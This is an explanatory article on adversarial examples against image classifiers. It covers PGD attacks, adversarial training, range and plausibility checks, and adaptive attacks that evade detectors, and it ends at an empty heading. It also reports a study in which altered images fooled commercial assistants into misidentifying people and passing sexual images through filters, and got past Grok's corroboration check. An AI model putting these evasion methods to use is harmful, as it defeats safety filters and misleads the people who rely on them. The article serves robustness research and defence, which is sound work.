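# Combining adversarial training with input and output plausibility checks against adversarial examples

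## What are adversarial examples, and what does each of the three defences do?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. To a person, the changed picture usually looks the same as the original. Adversarial training adds such pictures, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. A range check rejects an input when a pixel value or an internal feature lies outside the range seen in training. A plausibility check rejects a prediction that other evidence does not support, for instance when a second model returns a different label.

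Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". Adversarial examples were mostly a laboratory problem for years, but they are less so now. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using a method about a decade old and only publicly available image encoders. They then showed the images to commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests on passing one person off as another and on getting sexual images past filters, 22% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the task.

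### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences, which are positive and add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog give confidences of about 66%, 24% and 10%, so the label is "cat". The margin is the gap between the top score and the next one, here 1.0.

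An attacker adds a change δ to the image x. Without a limit on the size of δ, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm.

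Such budgets are a simplification, because real attackers can crop a picture or put a sticker on a sign and aren't limited to changes of 8/255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They still defend using them, because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a classifier that withstands the small changes may still fail against the realistic ones.

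*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a change of 3% per value can matter. If a score is a sum of n pixel values times weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, though no single pixel moves further. Suppose, for illustration, that the cat's margin of 1.0 over the dog is a weighted sum of 3,072 values with weights of size 0.02. A coordinated change of 8/255 per value can reduce the margin by 1.9, enough for the classifier to label the cat a dog. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the margin by about 0.03.

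Experiments are consistent with this. Szegedy's group added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but chosen to mislead the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A success rate means little without one, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out.

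The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and can at most send in images and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attackers can exploit the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network tends to fool others trained for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used this to attack commercial models whose internals they had never seen.

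Attacks do more damage when the attacker knows more about the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. A white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy and then transferred to the network, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images.

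A defence can look excellent against an attacker who knows little about it. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists what the attacker knows about the classifier separately from what the attacker knows about the detector, meaning any rule that accepts or refuses an input. An attacker can know every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, and many published detectors did well against such an attacker.

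### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, is still the standard benchmark. PGD adjusts the image to raise the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label low confidence. It does not change the network's weights, which ordinary training adjusts to lower the loss.

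1. Start from the original image plus a random change that fits the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, it gives the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original.
5. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

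The attack then repeats everything from the gradient onwards. In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and Π the return to the allowed region. As *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) spells out, that region takes in both the budget and the limits on valid pixels.

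This example shows one round on three invented pixel values. It uses the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, which are a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, where 255 corresponds to 1.

| | Original | Before the step | Gradient sign | After the step | Back within budget | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 120 | 125 | − | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Pixel B | 252 | 254 | + | 256 | 256 | 255 |
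| Pixel C | 60 | 53 | − | 51 | 52 | 52 |

Pixel A is within both limits, so it needs no correction. Pixel B is within its budget but outside the valid range of pixel values, so it is clipped to the nearest valid value. Pixel C differs from its original value by 9, which exceeds the budget, so the change is reduced to 8.

PGD with no random start and a single step as large as the whole budget is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Taking many small steps finds images with a higher loss, because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated images that PGD misses.

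The procedure can optimise quantities other than the classifier's loss. An attacker who knows about a detector can mount an adaptive attack by adding the detector's score to the quantity optimised at each step.

### Where the three defences act

Adversarial training takes place before the classifier is deployed. The developer repeatedly runs an attack such as PGD on the training images as the network changes, and trains the network to label the results correctly (formally, to minimise the loss under the worst change the budget allows). The deployed system differs from an ordinary classifier only in its weights, and it still answers every input. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did fail, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%, which makes the remaining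 errors hard to catch by looking for low confidence.

Input range checks test either the pixels or the features that the network computes from them in its inner layers. The developer records the usual range of each quantity on clean training images and rejects any input with a value outside its range. The simplest check, which requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, never rejects a PGD image because the last step of PGD clips the pixels to that range. A useful range must be narrower or apply to a quantity that the attacker controls less directly.

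Output plausibility checks examine the classifier's predictions. The simplest rejects any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, as in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020). Others compare the input with training images of the predicted class, consult a second model or test the label against known facts. Zhang and colleagues encountered something like a check against facts. They altered an image of a headline about a billionaire's death so that Grok, the assistant on the social network X, would perceive it as a photograph of Elon Musk. Grok rejected the story that someone famous had died, because nothing else corroborated it. Asking only who was in the picture avoided this check. Grok answered "Elon Musk", and a reader who saw the headline would wrongly conclude that he had died.

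A system that refuses an input needs another way to handle it. It may pass the input to a person. A vehicle could rely on a second sensor, such as radar, or slow down and stop safely. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, most of them made by cropping, masking or blurring rather than by methods like PGD. Attackers can also exploit refusal. Someone who cannot fool a car's classifier may instead try to trigger refusals so that the car stops in traffic.

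### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score, and that a test on 1,000 clean images and 200 successful adversarial examples produces these invented counts:

| Suspicion score | Clean images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 |
| Low | 950 | 40 |

If the system refuses everything with a medium or high score, it refuses 160 of the 200 adversarial examples, a true positive rate of 80%. The other 40 get through, a bypass rate of 20%. The system also refuses 50 of the 1,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 5%. Refusing only high scores lowers the false positive rate to 1% and the true positive rate to 50%.

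The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean image, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. These counts give an AUC of 0.88, which is fairly high, but the detector still misses half the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

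For this reason Stutz and colleagues do not report the AUC. They argue that a classifier must not refuse a significant share of good inputs, so they set the threshold to refuse at most 1% of correctly classified clean images and measure what gets past it. They count clean images as the positives, so their "99% true positive rate" is what is more commonly called a 1% false positive rate. False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the detector above, at its 5% setting, will refuse about 62 clean images for every attack it stops.

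### Do weak defences add up?

The argument for combining the defences is that they act at different points and use different evidence, so an image that gets past one might be caught by another. Aldahdooh and colleagues think a detector can be worth having even alongside a robust classifier, because when a robust and an ordinary classifier disagree about an image, someone has to find out whether an attack caused the disagreement.

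*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested the general idea of combining defences, with discouraging results. The researchers joined three published detectors on CIFAR-10, rejected an image if any of the three flagged it, and attacked the combination with full knowledge of how it worked. The average ℓ2 change needed for an attack rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is a rise from about half a brightness level to a little over four fifths of one, on a scale of 255. Part of the reason was that the detectors overlapped. Of the images built to evade one detector, 96% also evaded another, although only 21% of the images built to evade that second detector also evaded the first. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the warning that detectors which look reliable against attackers unaware of them often fail against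 informed ones.

But those three detectors were used with a classifier that had no adversarial training. A classifier that resists small changes forces the attacker to make larger ones or search harder, and either might make the attack easier to detect. Adversarial training might also change the features and confidences the checks depend on, which could help or hurt detection. The question is whether the three imperfect defences together stop more attacks than the best of them alone, when the attacker knows all three and needs only one image that gets past them.

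## How far does adversarial training protect a classifier?

Adversarial training protects a classifier against most small changes of the kind used in training, but is much less reliable against other kinds. When an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks now label about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while an undefended network labels none correctly.

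### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols are those of the PGD formula, with E for the average over images and S for the set of allowed changes, for instance every change with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. In the inner problem, the maximum over δ, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and looks for the most damaging change. In the outer problem, the minimum over θ, the developer looks for weights under which even the most damaging change does little harm.

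If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. But developers cannot compute this loss exactly for a large network. They approximate it with PGD, and a change that PGD misses may still fool the network. Proofs are possible for some networks, but with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a network from 2020 that is proven to label 32.24% of test images correctly under attack, but it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

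### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per image, using the budget and step size of the earlier example. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

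Suppose the network gives an unaltered picture of a cat 66% confidence for "cat". The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, which is 0.42 here. If the attack's seven steps lower the confidence to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce this higher loss. The weights will have changed by the time the same picture comes up again, so the attack starts again from a new random point.

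Each PGD step takes about as much computation as one ordinary weight adjustment, so training with seven steps per adjustment requires roughly eight times as much as training without them.

Step 4 might not lower the worst-case loss, because the new weights may have a different worst change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that if δ is the exact maximiser, a small weight adjustment that lowers the loss at δ also lowers the worst-case loss, so the developer can treat δ as fixed. Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions, because their standard components have kinks where no gradient exists and PGD only comes near the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

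The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD images, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every input, although they could learn the task from clean images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the layers ten times wider.

### Why it outlasted other defences

Many early defences stopped attacks without removing the adversarial examples. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) write that adaptive attacks can evade defensive distillation, feature squeezing, randomisation and input denoising, mostly because these defences relied on obfuscated gradients. For example, if a system rounds every colour to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by replacing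 the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Adversarial training has no such component to get around. The developer has also run nearly the same attack that a tester will run, many times on every training image. The original CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly against 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that need no hand tuning, one of which works without gradients. A version of the original network scores 44.04% against AutoAttack, so years of better attacks have lowered measured accuracy by less than two points. Four other defences on the RobustBench leaderboard, all from 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between zero and 1.35%.

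The similarity between training and testing helps only if the training attack is strong. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the one-step fast gradient sign method. At a budget of 8, the single step produced such a narrow set of images that the networks overfitted to them, and PGD defeated the networks completely. At smaller budgets the loss is closer to linear, so one step produces images near those that PGD would find, and one-step training becomes reasonable.

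Additions to an adversarially trained network have a poor record. The RobustBench figures include three cases where researchers took a robust network, added a component, and appeared to gain accuracy until someone ran an attack suited to the component:

| Added component | Network alone | With the component, standard attack | With the component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, a filter on internal features | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
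| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A layer based on differential equations | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In the third case, the stronger attack included images computed on the network without the extra layer. All three networks ended up below their starting points. None of these components rejects inputs, so the cases don't show whether detectors would do the same, but they are a reason to distrust a small gain from an added check until someone has attacked the check directly.

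### Robust accuracy in 2026

The table lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Undefended network | Leaderboard's best | Vision transformer (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% / 0% | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 94.78% / 0% | 95.54% / 84.97% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
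| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | 75.22% / 42.66% | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.52% / 0% | 78.62% / 59.68% | – |

The two ℓ∞ results for CIFAR come from the April 2026 leaderboard, and the others from RobustBench's September 2025 list. The CIFAR-10 leader under the ℓ∞ norm is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and the ImageNet leader is from *MIMIR* (2023). The last column shows results that the leaderboard does not list, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by Wu, Song and colleagues. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Until then, the leading CIFAR networks had been convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

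The ImageNet list is also incomplete. It omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reported record robust accuracy on ImageNet after adversarial training of very large models on web-scale data.

The leaderboard's best network correctly classifies about 937 of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 737 under attack. An attacker can therefore make it misclassify about 200 images that it would otherwise label correctly. An attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those 200, so the network's 73.71% accuracy under attack offers little protection in that case. A detector would have to catch most of the attacks on those 200 images to make a real difference.

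### What the robustness costs

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and the leading network also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real images and images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With real images alone, clean accuracy was 77.16%, and accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Generated images alone did almost as well as the best mixture.

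Adversarial training also takes more computation than it used to. Their best network trained for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), with ten attack steps per image, on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI processors. If one epoch is 50,000 images, as in ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the network trained on half a billion attacked images, which would take about 43 hours at the reported speed. The same architecture reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, so five times as much training added 2.8 points.

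It is harder to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of about eight points. The best network in the table now has higher clean accuracy than the undefended one. That comparison favors adversarial training, though, because the undefended network had far less training and none of the extra images. A fair test would compare the best network with an ordinarily trained one that has the same architecture and data.

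Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a measure of how much an attack changes the prediction. A larger β should make the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% but didn't improve robust accuracy, which was 71.22% at β = 2, peaked at 71.31% at β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. At least for this network, with this much data, a low β kept clean accuracy higher with almost no loss of robustness.

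On harder tasks, clean accuracy still conflicts with robustness. MixedNUTS, a method on the RobustBench leaderboard, combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. RobustBench lists its CIFAR-100 accuracy as 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the leader. Most users would probably give up less than one point of robust accuracy to gain nearly eight points of clean accuracy, but MixedNUTS also has to run two networks for every image.

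### Images inside the budget that still fail

Wang and Liu tested the common explanation for the remaining failures, which is that the network has not learned the hardest attacked images well enough. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they measured how far attacks moved the network's class scores from their values on the clean image. In a network without adversarial training, attacks that changed the label moved the scores further than attacks that didn't, as one would expect. After adversarial training, the successful attacks moved the scores less than the unsuccessful ones.

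They conclude that the decision boundary, the border between regions where the network gives different labels, lies too close to some images, so a small perturbation can push those images across it. Training the network to keep its scores even more constant under perturbation would then help little and might hurt, because the scores would carry less information about where the boundary should be. They instead propose making the scores change in proportion to the input, so that half of a perturbation produces half of its effect. They report better clean and robust accuracy on three datasets.

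Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples to the last layer. Most classifiers multiply the image's feature vector by a weight vector for each class and choose the class with the largest product. An alternative is to choose the class whose typical feature vector is nearest in Euclidean distance. Wang measured the angle between features and the correct class's vector in an ImageNet network of each type, and it averaged 66.8° with products and 74.3° with distances. At these angles, an attacker who shifts the features by a tenth of their length in the worst direction changes the product by about 25%, but changes the distance by at most about 8% if the feature and class vectors are equally long.

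The less sensitive layer is harder to attack but also worse at telling similar classes apart, which would make the trade-off depend partly on how the network uses its features to choose a class. I'd be cautious about the percentages, because a label depends on the gap between two scores, and when two distances are nearly equal, a small relative change is enough to change the label. Wang's proposed layer, which combines both rules, also contains an abrupt choice of class that obstructs gradients. Wang therefore attacked it through substitute networks to avoid repeating the mistake of the early defences.

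### Larger budgets

The min-max objective counts only errors inside S, the set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues also tested their trained networks against attacks with other budgets. At smaller budgets, accuracy was the same as at the training budget or better. For handwritten digits, where the training budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack budget exceeded 0.3.

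A developer can increase the training budget only so far. If two images of different classes differ by no more than twice the budget in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Photographs of different things are unlikely to be this close at a budget of 8/255. At 0.5 every pair is, because the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which was based only on one-step attacks.

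### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training under one norm does not cover attacks under another, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half of the full range, 16 times what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. If the attacker changes every value equally, the same ℓ2 budget allows only 2.3 brightness levels per value, compared with 8 under the ℓ∞ budget. A sticker exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by even more, since it can change a few pixels by any amount. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can also turn black pixels white, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

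Some resistance carries over to attacks under norms not used in training. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained only for the ℓ∞ norm, kept good accuracy against PGD under fairly large ℓ2 budgets. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that networks beginning with a few convolutional layers withstood unseen ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks better than networks that cut the image straight into patches. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all absolute pixel changes.

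Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. RobustBench reports a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, where an ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly and three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. RobustBench points out that fog is an unfavourable example. Adversarial training helps on average across the usual set of blurs, noises and weather effects. On the full CIFAR-10 version of that set, one ℓ∞-trained network scores 82.82%, against 73.46% for an ordinary one. On the ImageNet version, however, an ℓ∞-trained network scores slightly lower than an ordinary one, at 36.09% against 39.48%.

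An obvious response is to train again whenever a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using 12 types of attack, nine of which don't fit any of the usual norms. The nine include StAdv, which bends the image slightly, and ReColor, which shifts its colours. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks resisted StAdv poorly. Ten more epochs of training on StAdv alone made them more resistant to it but less resistant to ℓ2 attacks.

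Their remedy is based on a bound on the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks. This difference is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. Each distance is how far one of the attacks can move the class scores from their clean values, averaged over the images. The researchers therefore added a penalty on this movement to the training loss, both in the first training and in each later round. The penalty applies to the attack in use at the time, so the distance for an unseen attack can still be large.

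Dai and colleagues scored the networks by the share of images labelled correctly under every attack in the sequence. With ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor attacks, adding the penalty raised that share by 5.48 percentage points. Their definition of success allows a grace period after each new attack, during which the deployed network may make more errors while the developer retrains it.

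## How is a defence that can refuse inputs attacked and scored?

An attacker who faces a classifier with a detector needs an image that stays within the perturbation budget, gets a wrong label and passes every check. Finding one takes a more careful search than plain PGD. If the search fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may have been badly built, and the two look the same in a table of results. Many detectors have looked strong because the attacks used to test them were badly built.

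### Two hard conditions

Let f be the classifier and y the correct label. Let g be the detector's suspicion score minus its threshold, so that the system refuses an image when g is above zero. The attacker looks for an allowed change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and g(x + δ) ≤ 0.

Each additional check adds another inequality. A targeted attacker, who wants a particular wrong label t, replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = t.

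*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why the extra condition of passing the detector matters so much. In plain PGD, the attacker needs gradient steps only to reach the wrong label, because clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget. No operation as simple turns a suspicious image into the nearest one that the detector accepts, so the attacker has to use gradient steps to pursue both the wrong label and a low suspicion score, and these steps may conflict.

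### One loss for both goals

The obvious approach is to add the two goals together and minimise

L(f, x + δ, t) + λ · g(x + δ),

where L is now small when the classifier is confident in the target label t, and λ sets how much the detector counts.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) used a neater version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, treating "adversarial" as one more class. Its score is the highest ordinary class score multiplied by one plus the detector's score. If the highest ordinary score is 5 and the detector's score is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and the system refuses the image. If the detector's score is −0.2, the extra class scores 4 and the system keeps the ordinary label. The attacker can then run an ordinary targeted attack on this enlarged classifier, because any image it labels "dog" has also passed the detector.

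If the attack optimises a weighted sum, the weight λ on the detector's term is hard to choose. If λ is too large, the image easily passes the detector, but the classifier still labels it correctly. If λ is too small, the classifier confidently mislabels the image, but the detector rejects it. Bryniarski and colleagues call both failures perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met. The best λ may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works.

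### Steps that do not undo each other

Their first remedy, selective PGD, works on one goal at a time. If the classifier does not yet give the image the target label, the next step follows the classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it follows the detector's. This avoids steps towards a goal already met, but a step towards one goal can still undo progress on the other.

Orthogonal PGD also removes the part of each step that conflicts with evading the detector. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the direction that most favours the wrong label is (5, 1), and the direction that most lowers the detector's suspicion score is (−1, 1). A small step along either (5, 1) or the sum of the two directions, (4, 2), raises the suspicion score. Orthogonal PGD subtracts from (5, 1) its component along (−1, 1), which leaves (3, 3). This is at right angles to (−1, 1), so a small step along it hardly changes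 the suspicion score, and it keeps about 70% of the progress towards the wrong label. In this example, a weighted sum with λ = 2 would give the same direction, but the right weight changes from step to step, and orthogonal PGD in effect recomputes it each time.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled both classifier and detector at a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. For the new attacks, the threshold refuses 5% of clean images.

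| Detector | What it examines | Earlier tests | Orthogonal PGD | Selective PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Resemblance to decoy weaknesses planted in the network | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations inside the network | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
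| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | – |

At the more usual budget of 8/255, orthogonal PGD succeeded every time against all four. Even with thresholds that refuse half of all clean images, it succeeded in 62% to 98% of cases. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others because the researchers replaced that detector's original decision rule with a small neural network.

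Selective PGD did much better than orthogonal PGD against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget, so the more elaborate attack is not always stronger. Orthogonal PGD removes the component that the two gradients share, which also discards movement that would help both goals when the gradients agree. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

Developers can also use the same attacks to train a detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this training as a contest in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the developer changes the detector's weights to lower it.

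### Imitating a clean image

Some checks give the attacker no useful gradient, for example because they count something, compare the input with stored images, or run a long procedure. An attacker can often get past such a check by imitating an image it already accepts, without working out how the check responds to each pixel.

The earlier cat picture has scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The attacker picks a real photograph of a dog that passes the check and has scores of, say, 0.6, 2.3 and 0.2. PGD then changes the cat picture to bring its scores as close as possible to those of the dog photograph. If the match is good, the classifier answers "dog", and a check that uses only the class scores cannot distinguish the altered cat picture from the real dog photograph. The attacker can match the features of an inner layer in the same way. A check that uses the pixels directly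 would need a different attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) applied score matching to a detector called The Odds are Odd, which adds random noise to an input and looks for unusual shifts in the gaps between class scores. The detector's developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. Score matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the resulting images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the researchers also averaged over the noise while computing each attack step, the detector caught none.

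This detector easily spots ordinary attacks because they produce atypical images. PGD pushes an image so deep into the wrong class that the classifier is more confident than it would be about a typical photograph. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop just across the boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. Clean images usually fall between these extremes, and an attack that imitates them puts the adversarial example there too.

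Tramèr and colleagues expect score matching to work poorly on an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier research found it hard to make such a classifier's scores for one image resemble those for an image of another class. They leave open how well the detector would work with a robust classifier and whether a better attack on the two together exists.

### When the attack fails for its own reasons

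One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined runs the network 30 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and refuses the image if the answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner attacked it through the extra "adversarial" class. An evaluator who stopped after that attack could have reported a fairly good defence.

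The attack had failed because no single constant could balance the detector's uncertainty against the class scores throughout the search. The detector computed its uncertainty from softmax confidences, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, while the class scores usually vary by about one order of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner dropped the combined function. They took several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and looked for a change that made every copy give the target label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

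The randomness made the attack harder, raising the average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. People still could not see the change, but Carlini and Wagner judged this the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was not completely broken. The average is more than twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses, so the detector might have kept some value under that budget. This is weak evidence, however, because the attacks were targeted, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label usually needs a smaller change.

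A loss can also be easy to optimise but have the wrong target. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For example, suppose each class has its own detector, and the system consults only the detector for the predicted class. An attack that tries to satisfy the detectors of all the wrong classes uses its budget on checks the system will never run.

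If an attack that takes the detector into account does no better than one that ignores it, the search for adversarial examples has probably failed. Another sign of a failed search is accuracy that stays above chance at a very large perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in one defence's published results for handwritten digits, where attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 did not bring accuracy to zero.

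*AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations and found that only a few outperformed all the rest. An evaluator who picks a common implementation may therefore overestimate a defence, even if the attack's loss is correct.

### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2020

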